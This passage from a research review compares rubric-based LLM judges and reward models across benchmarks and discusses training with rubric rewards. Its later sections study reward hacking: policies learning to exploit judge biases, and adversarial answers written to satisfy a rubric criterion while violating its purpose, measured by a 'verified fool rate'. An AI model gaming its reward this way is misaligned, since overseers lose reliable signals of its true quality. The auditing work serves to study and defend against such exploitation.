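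How a judge applies the rubric also matters. *Judging in Latent Space* (Yuan, Liang and colleagues, October 2026) compares three judges trained from Qwen3-8B on the same data and given the same rubrics. The first gives only a verdict. The second, Rubric-RM, writes an analysis of each answer against each criterion before giving its verdict. The third, LatentGRM, does this analysis in a compressed form that isn't text. The table shows each judge's accuracy in percent when it takes a majority of five votes.

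| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Precise instructions | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 91.6 | 67.4 | 41.6 | 86.6 |
| Rubric-RM | 91.8 | 70.5 | 45.0 | 81.1 |
| LatentGRM | 89.9 | 73.0 | 43.4 | 87.5 |

Writing an analysis before answering helps judges with hard chat and precise instructions but lowers their accuracy on focus by 5.5 points. Perhaps a judge that works through the criteria gives an off-topic essay credit for good structure, while one that answers immediately notices that the essay is off topic.

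LatentGRM replaces about eight tokens of written analysis with one vector:

$$z_i = \sum_{v \in S_i} p_{i,v}\, E[v]$$

Here $S_i$ contains the model's ten most likely tokens at step $i$, $p_{i,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ after rescaling so that the ten sum to 1, and $E[v]$ is the model's vector for that token. The judge passes this weighted average to its next step instead of a single token. It takes 64 to 79 steps, while Rubric-RM writes 580 to 720 tokens, and it runs six to seven times faster. It averages 69.0% across eight test sets, compared with 68.1% for Rubric-RM.

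Nobody can read these vectors directly, so Yuan and colleagues tested whether they depend on the rubric. For 398 pairs, they changed one criterion to favor a particular answer, which raised the log-odds of choosing that answer by 4.58 on average. When they restored the original rubric in the prompt but kept the vectors produced under the changed one, the log-odds were still 2.75 higher than with the original vectors. The vectors therefore carry much of the rubric's effect. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect.

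### Mathematics, factuality and JudgeBench

Rubrics made no difference to GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on RewardBench 2's math prompts, where its three scores are within about one prompt of each other. A judge that can solve the problem gains nothing from being told to prefer the correct solution. Skywork is 8 points behind, possibly because it scores an answer without first working through the problem. It is less clear why self-generated rubrics lowered the judge's accuracy by 11 points on RewardBench's reasoning pairs but did no harm on math.

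On factuality, SVR gained 4.0 points and self-generated rubrics lost 3.4. SVR's gain amounts to about 19 prompts, which is more than noise if the rubrics changed fewer than about 90 verdicts. A reusable criterion can't contain the facts needed for a new question, so SVR probably helps by focusing the judge on the claims instead of the presentation. One of its most heavily weighted criteria requires all factual claims to be accurate.

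JudgeBench mostly tests whether the judge can find the correct answer, and the 32-billion-parameter judges that reason at length do best on it. RRM-32B is 7 points ahead of ReVeR on reasoning and 5 ahead on knowledge, although JudgeBench has too few reasoning pairs to rule out luck. ReVeR also loses points for ties, which count as errors. When ReVeR scored each answer five times and compared the averages, its accuracy rose to 83.9% on reasoning and 69.2% on knowledge. RRM-32B scores about the same with a single judgment, so ReVeR's small size doesn't fully explain the gap. Averaging breaks ties and cancels random errors, and RRM-32B might gain from repeated judgments as well.

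### Safety

With self-generated rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on safety rose by 1.1 points on RewardBench 2, fell by 3.3 on RewardBench, and fell by 11 on RubricBench, though that last drop is only nine of 80 pairs. Poor safety scores are commonly attributed to generated rubrics leaving out the rule that a model should refuse harmful requests, but these results don't support that as a general explanation.

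Learned rubrics reduced safety accuracy more. SVR judged 49 fewer of RewardBench 2's 450 safety prompts correctly than the plain judge did, and it also lost 8.6 points on RewardBench's safety pairs. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the small number of safety criteria in the bank, but the selector uses those few criteria heavily, even on RubricBench, where only 7% of the prompts concern safety.

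The content of the criteria may be a bigger problem than their number. One criterion is whether the refusal is clear and easy to understand, which concerns how a model refuses and not whether it should. This matters because some of the safety prompts are harmless, and the good answer to those is the one that helps. SVR's instruction-following criteria could also cause wrong judgments. When a user requests a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, the criterion about fulfilling the user's explicit instruction favors the three bad answers over the refusal. The same criterion could explain both SVR's best result and its worst. Rubric-ARM fits this explanation, since its training emphasizes explicit requirements and it scored only 40.0% on RewardBench 2's safety prompts. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to check which criteria decided the 49 lost prompts.

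Skywork scored 96.7% on these prompts, and Sun and colleagues note that its developers trained it on safety-specific preference data. The labels follow a policy with too many exceptions to express in a handful of one-sentence criteria, but a reward model can learn it from thousands of examples.

The order reverses on RubricBench's safety pairs, where SVR got five more pairs right than Skywork, which scored 77.5%. Human-written rubrics did better than either, so adding a few criteria from people who know the policy might fix much of SVR's weakness.

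### Rubrics used only in training

A judge can also learn from rubrics during training and then work without them. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, describe such a method, published in November. Two strong models, GPT-6.1-Sol and DeepSeek-4.1-flash, first scored the answers in 10,000 preference pairs from 1 to 5 on accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity, using a rubric with 25 criteria. The researchers had already trained a Qwen3 model as an ordinary reward model. They froze it and added five small probes that learn to predict the five scores from the model's internal activity. The score of answer $y$ to prompt $q$ is the average of the probes' predictions:

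$$R(q,y) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} s_k(q,y)$$

ProbeRM is not given the rubric when it judges, and it generates no text. It was more than four times faster than Rubric-RM on 1,000 pairs of answers from an educational app. Teachers had chosen the better answer in each pair, so the last column below records human preference. The rows marked "fixed rubric" use the same list of criteria for every prompt. The Auto-Rubric method learned this list from HelpSteer3.

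| Judge | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench, 620 pairs | RM-Bench | Teachers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no rubric | 49.1 | 26.0 | 67.1 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, fixed rubric | 53.9 | 18.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 |
| ProbeRM, 4B | 68.2 | 61.5 | 73.0 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, no rubric | 52.3 | 51.3 | 70.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, fixed rubric | 57.8 | 52.7 | 62.1 | 50.5 |
| ProbeRM, 8B | 69.5 | 65.3 | 73.0 | 64.4 |
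| GLM5.3-flash, no rubric | 68.8 | 61.6 | 79.9 | 60.1 |

ProbeRM's 8-billion-parameter version agrees with the teachers more often than any other judge tested, including the much newer GLM5.3-flash. It is less certain that the rubric is the reason. A single probe trained to predict the average of the five scores did almost as well. Over the four benchmarks, it averaged 65.9% against ProbeRM's 66.0% at 4 billion parameters, and 67.0% against 68.1% at 8 billion. The reward models without any probes averaged only 61.3% and 62.5%. Most of the gain therefore comes from the two strong models' scores rather than from splitting them into five qualities. The researchers didn't test having those models score the answers without a rubric.

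The probes also respond more to some faults than to others. When a model edited 200 good answers to make them less accurate, the accuracy score fell by only 0.15 on average. Edits that made the same answers less clear lowered the clarity score by 0.93. The two kinds of edit may have differed in severity. Still, $R$ weights the five scores equally, so an unclear answer could easily lose more than a false one.

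Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, use the explanations that HelpSteer3's annotators wrote for their choices. From 12,000 of these, a helper model learns to list the points that a good comparison of two answers should mention. It then writes such lists for 48,000 pairs that have only labels. The judge in training writes a comparison and names a winner. If it names the wrong one, its reward is 0. If it names the right one, its reward is

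$$1 + \lambda\,\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

where $m$ is the number of points it covers correctly, $u$ the number it misses, $e$ the number it gets wrong, and $\lambda$ a fixed weight. If it covers two of four points, misses one and gets one wrong, the fraction is 4/7, or 0.57. A lucky guess with a poor explanation therefore earns less than a well-reasoned choice.

With Qwen3-4B, this training raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 to 65.4%, compared with 62.3% for the same model trained only on whether it named the right winner. On HelpSteer3's human choices, accuracy was 77.1%, compared with 75.2%. Gemma3-12B gained 4.2 points on RewardBench 2 and 1.9 on HelpSteer3. These gains are modest, but they require nothing extra when the judge is in use, because it no longer needs a rubric.

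### Small and large judges

Gunjal and colleagues (2025) report that rubrics help small judges most. They took practitioner-approved answers to medical questions and made a worse version of each through controlled edits. Judges of different sizes then scored both versions from 1 to 10. Rubrics made every judge more accurate, but helped the small ones most, which narrowed the gap to the large ones. The small judge Qwen-7B-Instruct also benefited most when judges were used to train models. Rubrics raised the score of the model trained with it by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly to the level of models trained with larger judges.

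In these tests, stronger models wrote the rubrics from reference answers, so the rubrics could contain medical knowledge that a small judge lacked. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less. The edited answers may also have made the test unusually easy for judges with rubrics, since an answer with an important fact removed fails any criterion that requires that fact.

Rubrics no longer help small models more than large ones when the judge has to write its own. In Sun and colleagues' tests on RubricBench, self-generated rubrics raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.8 points but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 55.3% to 53.9%. SVR's criteria also helped the smaller model less, adding 22.1 points compared with 27.6 for the larger one. These criteria are general, unlike rubrics written from reference answers, so the judge has to work out what an accurate or complete answer would contain.

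The fixed rubric in the ProbeRM tests had mixed effects on small judges. It raised the scores of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B by about 5 points on RewardBench 2 but lowered them by 13 and 8.5 points, respectively, on RM-Bench. It also raised Qwen3-4B's agreement with teachers from 16.1% to 50.9%, but this probably isn't a gain in judgment, since 50.9% is no better than guessing. Ties and unreadable verdicts counted as errors, so the rubric may simply have made the model give a usable answer more often.

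A small judge's score without a rubric also depends heavily on the set-up. Xie and colleagues measured 74.4% for Qwen3-8B on RewardBench 2, 22 points more than in the ProbeRM tests, although both studies found that a fixed rubric added about 6 points. The 22-point gap may depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Li and colleagues switched off Qwen3-4B's reasoning and measured 52.3% on RewardBench 2 and 69.9% on RM-Bench, close to its scores in the ProbeRM table. Peng and colleagues found that small models were also more sensitive to prompt phrasing when checking single criteria. Some reported gains from rubrics may therefore come from a better prompt.

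At the other end of the scale, GPT-5.4 is the newest large commercial model in these comparisons. Sun and colleagues tested it on RubricBench.

| Domain | GPT-5.4, no rubric | GPT-5.4, self-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 53.1 | 55.9 |
| Instruction following | 66.1 | 71.0 |
| STEM | 69.6 | 65.6 |
| Coding | 64.9 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 56.3 | 51.2 |
| **All pairs** | 61.1 | 60.3 |

The gains are in chat and instruction following, and the losses are where the judge needs to know the solution or the policy. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance. Still, having a stronger model write the rubrics evidently isn't enough to solve the problem. Sun and colleagues didn't test GPT-5.4 with SVR or human-written rubrics, so we don't know whether those would help it as much as they helped GPT-OSS-120B.

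### The scores to beat

Rubric judges can be compared with the best scores by judges without rubrics, although no single judge leads everywhere. On RewardBench 2, Skywork's five domain scores average 84.3%, while GPT-OSS-120B averages 81.5% with SVR and 80.5% without a rubric. These averages leave out Ties, so they aren't comparable with ProbeRM's 69.5% or the 72.7% that Li and colleagues report for UniRRM-14B.

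On JudgeBench's 350 GPT-4o pairs, the highest score without a rubric was o3-mini's 80.9%. GPT-4o with RRD and GPT-OSS-120B with five-role rubrics both scored lower. On PPE's user votes, the best reward model compared in *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang et al., September 2026) scored 70.6%, about three points below GPT-4o with RRD.

None of the skill-by-skill comparisons uses those votes. The PPE scores that Yuan and colleagues report, 63.1% for LatentGRM and 62.9% for Rubric-RM, cover only instruction-following pairs from the correctness part. On HelpSteer3, which does record human choices, the 8-billion-parameter version of Rubric-RM scored 70.0%, while plain Qwen3-4B scored 72.1% in Li and colleagues' tests. The two papers may have prepared the test pairs differently, but these figures are no evidence that a rubric brings a small judge closer to human annotators.

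Because the judges' strengths differ so much by skill, combining them could work better than choosing one. Using SVR for precise instructions, plain GPT-OSS-120B for math, and Skywork for factuality, safety and focus would average 89.5% on RewardBench 2's five domains, 5 points above Skywork alone. That figure is optimistic because it depends on choosing the best judge for each domain after seeing the results, and a real system would first have to classify each prompt.

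## What benchmark accuracy says about training and exploitation

A benchmark tests a judge on answers that already exist. When the judge supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, the model in training changes its answers to raise its score, so the judge soon has to score answers unlike any in the benchmark. A judge that is wrong on 20% of fixed pairs may do little harm if its errors are random, but it can do a lot if they all favor something the model can easily learn to produce, such as longer answers.

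### Picking the best of several answers

Best-of-N selection is the mildest way to optimize against a judge, and it leaves the model unchanged. The model writes N answers, the judge scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model selects the best of several answers. A fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests, which cover mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87. The Factuality domain was the best predictor. Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

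The researchers used a weak model to write the answers because stronger models got so many questions right that choosing among their answers made little difference. The 0.87 therefore applies when there are many bad answers to avoid.

### Training with the same kind of reward model

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

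| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched to the model in training | 9 | 50–69 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched but very weak | 3 | 6–42 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Mismatched | 5 | 66–73 | 54.5–58.5 |

RewardBench 2 scores identified the reward models that were too weak to use. A reward model was mismatched if it came from a different version of Llama than the model being trained or had learned from preferences on different prompts. Among matched reward models that scored above about 50, the choice of reward model made no visible difference to the training results. One mismatched reward model had the highest RewardBench 2 score of all 17 but improved the trained model by only 0.4 points, while a matched one that scored 50 improved it by 6.1. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the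 model itself.

Frick and colleagues designed PPE to predict the results of training. These experiments allow an independent check because the paper also gives PPE scores for the same 17 reward models. The table shows correlations recalculated from the published scores, excluding the three very weak models.

| Benchmark | Best-of-16 selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
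| PPE, users' votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.85 | −0.72 |

Both parts of PPE predict best-of-16 results at least as well as RewardBench 2 does, although 14 models are too few to show that either part predicts them better. Neither benchmark predicts the results of reinforcement learning. The negative correlations arise because several of the mismatched models have high benchmark scores and the matched models' results are too similar to rank, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. Including the three weak models changes the correlation between RewardBench 2 and the training results from −0.72 to 0.72.

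The training scores may also hide exploitation, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each reward model's runs. If a model improves at first and then gets worse as it learns to exploit the reward, the best checkpoint will come from before the decline.

### How a rubric score steers a model

All of these results concern reward models. Fu and colleagues used rubric judges as the reward instead, with an algorithm called GRPO. For each prompt, the model in training writes a group of answers, eight in this case, and the algorithm compares their scores. The advantage of answer $i$ is

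$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $S_i$ is its rubric score, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If all eight answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Ties therefore waste training data, whereas their effect on benchmark accuracy depends partly on how the benchmark scores them.

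The formula also discards the size of the differences. If seven answers score 0.6 and one scores 0.7, that one has an advantage of about 2.6, the same as if it had scored 1.0. A wrong verdict on one minor criterion can therefore change the model as much as a real improvement. Benchmark accuracy counts random and systematic errors equally, but random errors mostly cancel out over thousands of prompts, while a consistent bias pushes the model in the same direction every time.

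### Results with rubric rewards

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, and GPT-OSS-120B checked the answers against them. The researchers tested the trained models on BiGGen Bench, which covers nine general skills, and on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations. The JudgeBench column shows GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy as a judge when it wrote its own rubrics with each method.

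| Rubrics used as the reward | JudgeBench accuracy | BiGGen Bench | HealthBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 57.8 | 25.6 |
| One evaluator, prompt alone | 56.5 | 60.0 | 26.0 |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 64.0 | 61.1 | 27.0 |
| One evaluator, with a sample answer | 67.8 | 62.0 | 28.7 |
| Five roles (MRRG) | 74.8 | 63.7 | 32.1 |

The four methods rank in the same order in every column. This is encouraging evidence that a more accurate rubric judge is also a better guide for training, but it comes from only four methods and one small model. The methods span 18 points in JudgeBench accuracy, but only 3.7 points on BiGGen Bench and 6.1 on HealthBench-Hard. BiGGen Bench has 765 test items, so MRRG's 1.7-point lead over the next method could be luck.

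Even rubrics based on the prompt alone, which did poorly on the preference benchmarks, improved the model slightly. The comparison doesn't include a judge without a rubric as the reward, so it can't show whether the improvement required a rubric.

On HealthBench-Hard, MRRG raised communication quality from 40.6 to 55.1 but accuracy only from 21.5 to 24.3. The single evaluator with a sample answer did better on accuracy, at 25.8. Communication and instruction following together account for over two thirds of MRRG's gain. A medical chatbot that communicates much better but is only slightly more accurate may be more persuasive when it is wrong.

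On BiGGen Bench's safety tasks, MRRG raised the score from 61.7 to 66.7, while the other three methods lowered it to between 55.7 and 61.1. So a model can improve on average while getting worse at a skill its reward covers poorly.

### Reward earned from the model's own judge

The most striking training results are for RRD, the method that repeatedly splits and filters criteria. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 4,000 prompts from the same collection of conversations. With RRD, the reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, compared with 10% to 20% with other rubrics.

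These percentages don't show that the RRD models became better than the others, because each model was rewarded under a different rubric. A percentage increase also depends heavily on the starting score. If scores run from 0 to 1, a model that starts at 0.8 can gain at most 25%, while one that starts at 0.3 can gain up to 233%. RRD's narrow criteria are demanding, so starting scores are probably low. Low starting scores help training because they leave differences for the model to learn from. But a large rise could mean that the model found an easy way to get high scores from the judge.

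Tests with criteria other than RRD's own rubrics are better evidence. Shen and colleagues report that RRD produced the best models on BiGGen Bench and HealthBench-Hard. On BiGGen Bench, the trained Qwen model scored 82.8% and the Llama model 71.1%. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen gained 16.0 points for instruction following, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. The improvement from RRD training therefore extended beyond its own rubrics, although here too accuracy improved less than instruction following.

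Even these tests aren't fully independent of the training method. Both benchmarks score answers against written criteria for each task, and a language model usually does the scoring. If the judges used in training and testing both overrate long or confident answers, a model that learns to write such answers will score higher with both. Having people compare answers from before and after training would test more directly whether a rubric reward produces answers that people prefer, but neither study reports such a comparison.

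### Human and synthetic rubrics in training

On RubricBench, judges were over 20 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with self-generated ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues found no such advantage in training. The model trained with human-written rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench, and the one trained with synthetic rubrics scored 35.9%.

The two results are compatible. A RubricBench judge writes its criteria from the prompt alone, while the synthetic rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* draw on a reference answer, which can supply medical facts that a model would otherwise leave out. Researchers also selected RubricBench's pairs to be misleading. In training, a rubric can miss the decisive criterion on some prompts and still be useful on average. The 1.1-point difference suggests that a good reference answer can replace much of the work of writing rubrics by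 hand, but it is not evidence that synthetic rubrics are better.

### Auditing reusable rubrics

These training results don't show how easily a model could earn a high score it doesn't deserve. In a small experiment on this, Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers that met every criterion of a rubric but were otherwise as poor as possible. The better these answers are, the fewer gaps the rubric has. But GPT-4o also rated the answers, so the result depends on how GPT-4o judges quality.

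Roy and colleagues studied the problem more thoroughly with PReMISE, a framework that finds reusable criteria in preference data, audits them, and repairs any weaknesses found. To find criteria, a model lists 5 to 15 differences between the two answers in each of 1,000 preference pairs. PReMISE then merges similar criteria, but only if no answer could score high on one and low on the other. On the UltraFeedback dataset, merging reduced 3,151 candidates to 711. PReMISE kept the 40 with the most support and chose 20 of them that were both common and different from one another.

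The audit covers four properties:

- **Structure.** Three language models check whether each criterion measures one thing, is consistent, is answerable from the available material, translates into a concrete question, and has clear limits. A criterion gets one point for each.
- **Reliability.** Several judges score the same answers, one judge repeats its verdicts five times, and the researchers reword the criteria to see whether the scores change.
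- **Preference fit.** A judge with the rubric predicts people's choices on new pairs. The researchers also measure how many prompts the criteria apply to and how much the criteria overlap.
- **Resistance to exploitation.** One model writes answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its purpose. A judge scores them from 0 to 10, and a third model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring answer is a real exploit.

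Roy and colleagues measure overlap with what they call effective dimensionality:

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies along the $i$-th independent direction. If 20 criteria always rise and fall together, $D$ is 1. If they are unrelated and vary equally, it is 20. The 20 PReMISE criteria for UltraFeedback have a $D$ of 15.

The measure of exploitation for a criterion is the verified fool rate:

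$$\text{VFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{I}[s_i \ge 7]\,v_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of attempts (500 per criterion), $s_i$ is the judge's score for attempt $i$, and $v_i$ is 1 if the third model confirms an exploit and 0 otherwise. An attempt counts only if it fools the judge and violates the purpose of the criterion.

### No rubric leads on everything

Roy and colleagues compared their criteria with those from five other methods. Inverse CAI, Auto-Rubric, AutoRule and CritiQ learn criteria from preferences, while AgentEval generates them from a task description. The table gives averages over four preference datasets. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha among three judges.

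| Rubric | Structure (out of 5) | Agreement | Verified fool rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.558 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.319 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.513 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.358 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.582 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| PReMISE, as found | 4.21 | 0.531 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, selected | 3.83 | 0.499 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
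| PReMISE, rewritten | 4.39 | 0.519 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

No source leads on all four properties. Judges agree well when they use Inverse CAI's criteria, but these are the easiest to exploit. The judges may agree because they all accept the same misleading answers. AutoRule and AgentEval would score the same on a preference benchmark, but exploits succeed about half the time against AutoRule and a third of the time against AgentEval.

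A low fool rate isn't always a sign of quality. On UltraFeedback, each Auto-Rubric criterion applies to only 3% of prompts on average, so an attacker rarely has a suitable target. AgentEval's criteria are few and general, and Roy and colleagues argue that specific criteria are easier to exploit because an attacker can see what to imitate. For example, an answer that merely looks well supported may satisfy a criterion that requires claims to rest on evidence.

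### Selecting criteria by preference

The first version of PReMISE's rubrics had lower accuracy than the rubrics from any of the other five methods, because it prioritized criteria that often separate two answers, regardless of which answer people prefer. Brevity, for example, distinguishes many pairs, but people may prefer the shorter answer only half the time. Dropping criteria that don't favor the preferred answer often enough raised average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

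Most of this gain comes from UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. Averaged over the three judges and two prompts, accuracy rose by 10.5 points on UltraFeedback but by only about 1.4 on the other three datasets, which record human choices. The repair therefore increased the judges' agreement with GPT-4 much more than their agreement with people.

Selecting criteria also only restored the accuracy of a plain judge. One of the six combinations of judge and prompt has no usable baseline, because the judge often refused to fill in rubric scores when it had no rubric. Across the other five, accuracy averaged 68.7% with no rubric, 68.5% with the selected criteria and 65.1% with the original ones. Auto-Rubric, the best of the other methods, also averaged 68.7%. None of the six sources gave these judges a clear advantage in predicting preferences. A reusable rubric may still be worth having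 because people can read and correct it, but these results don't support using one to improve accuracy.

### Rewriting criteria to resist exploitation

The second repair rewords the criterion. A model is given examples of answers that the judge wrongly accepted or rejected, and it proposes edits from a fixed list. An edit can limit when the criterion applies, cap the score of an answer with a particular fault, state what shouldn't earn credit, or replace an abstract quality with something observable. The revised criterion can't exceed 150 words. PReMISE accepts it only if it reduces exploitation on held-out examples without making the judge less reliable on them.

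Rewriting lowered the verified fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed, from 0.531 to 0.519. Dropping the reliability requirement lowered the fool rate further, to 29.9%, but also lowered agreement to 0.488. Applying the stricter version to the preference-selected criteria reduced their fool rate from 43.2% to about 38%.

Accuracy on preference pairs hardly changed, from 65.0% before rewriting to 64.9% after it. A benchmark like PPE would therefore not have detected a ten-point improvement in resistance to exploitation, or a decline of the same size. This is probably because ordinary preference pairs contain few answers written to deceive the judge.

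The fool rate is approximate. Three people checked 42 high-scoring answers and judged 19 to be exploits. The verifying model flagged 22, including 16 of those 19. Most of its false alarms were correct answers that looked suspicious. Errors like these could shift the rate by several points, but they could explain the whole improvement only if they differed before and after rewriting. A stronger attacker might also find exploits that this one missed. The test also attacks one criterion at a time, and an answer that exploits one criterion may lose points on the other 19 criteria.

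Roy and colleagues didn't train a model with either version of their rubrics. Training involves far more than 500 attempts and reinforces whatever earns a reward, so even at a fool rate of 36%, a model would still produce many answers that fool the judge. Training one copy of a model with the original criteria and another with the rewritten ones, then having people compare their answers, would show whether rewriting the criteria makes a practical difference.
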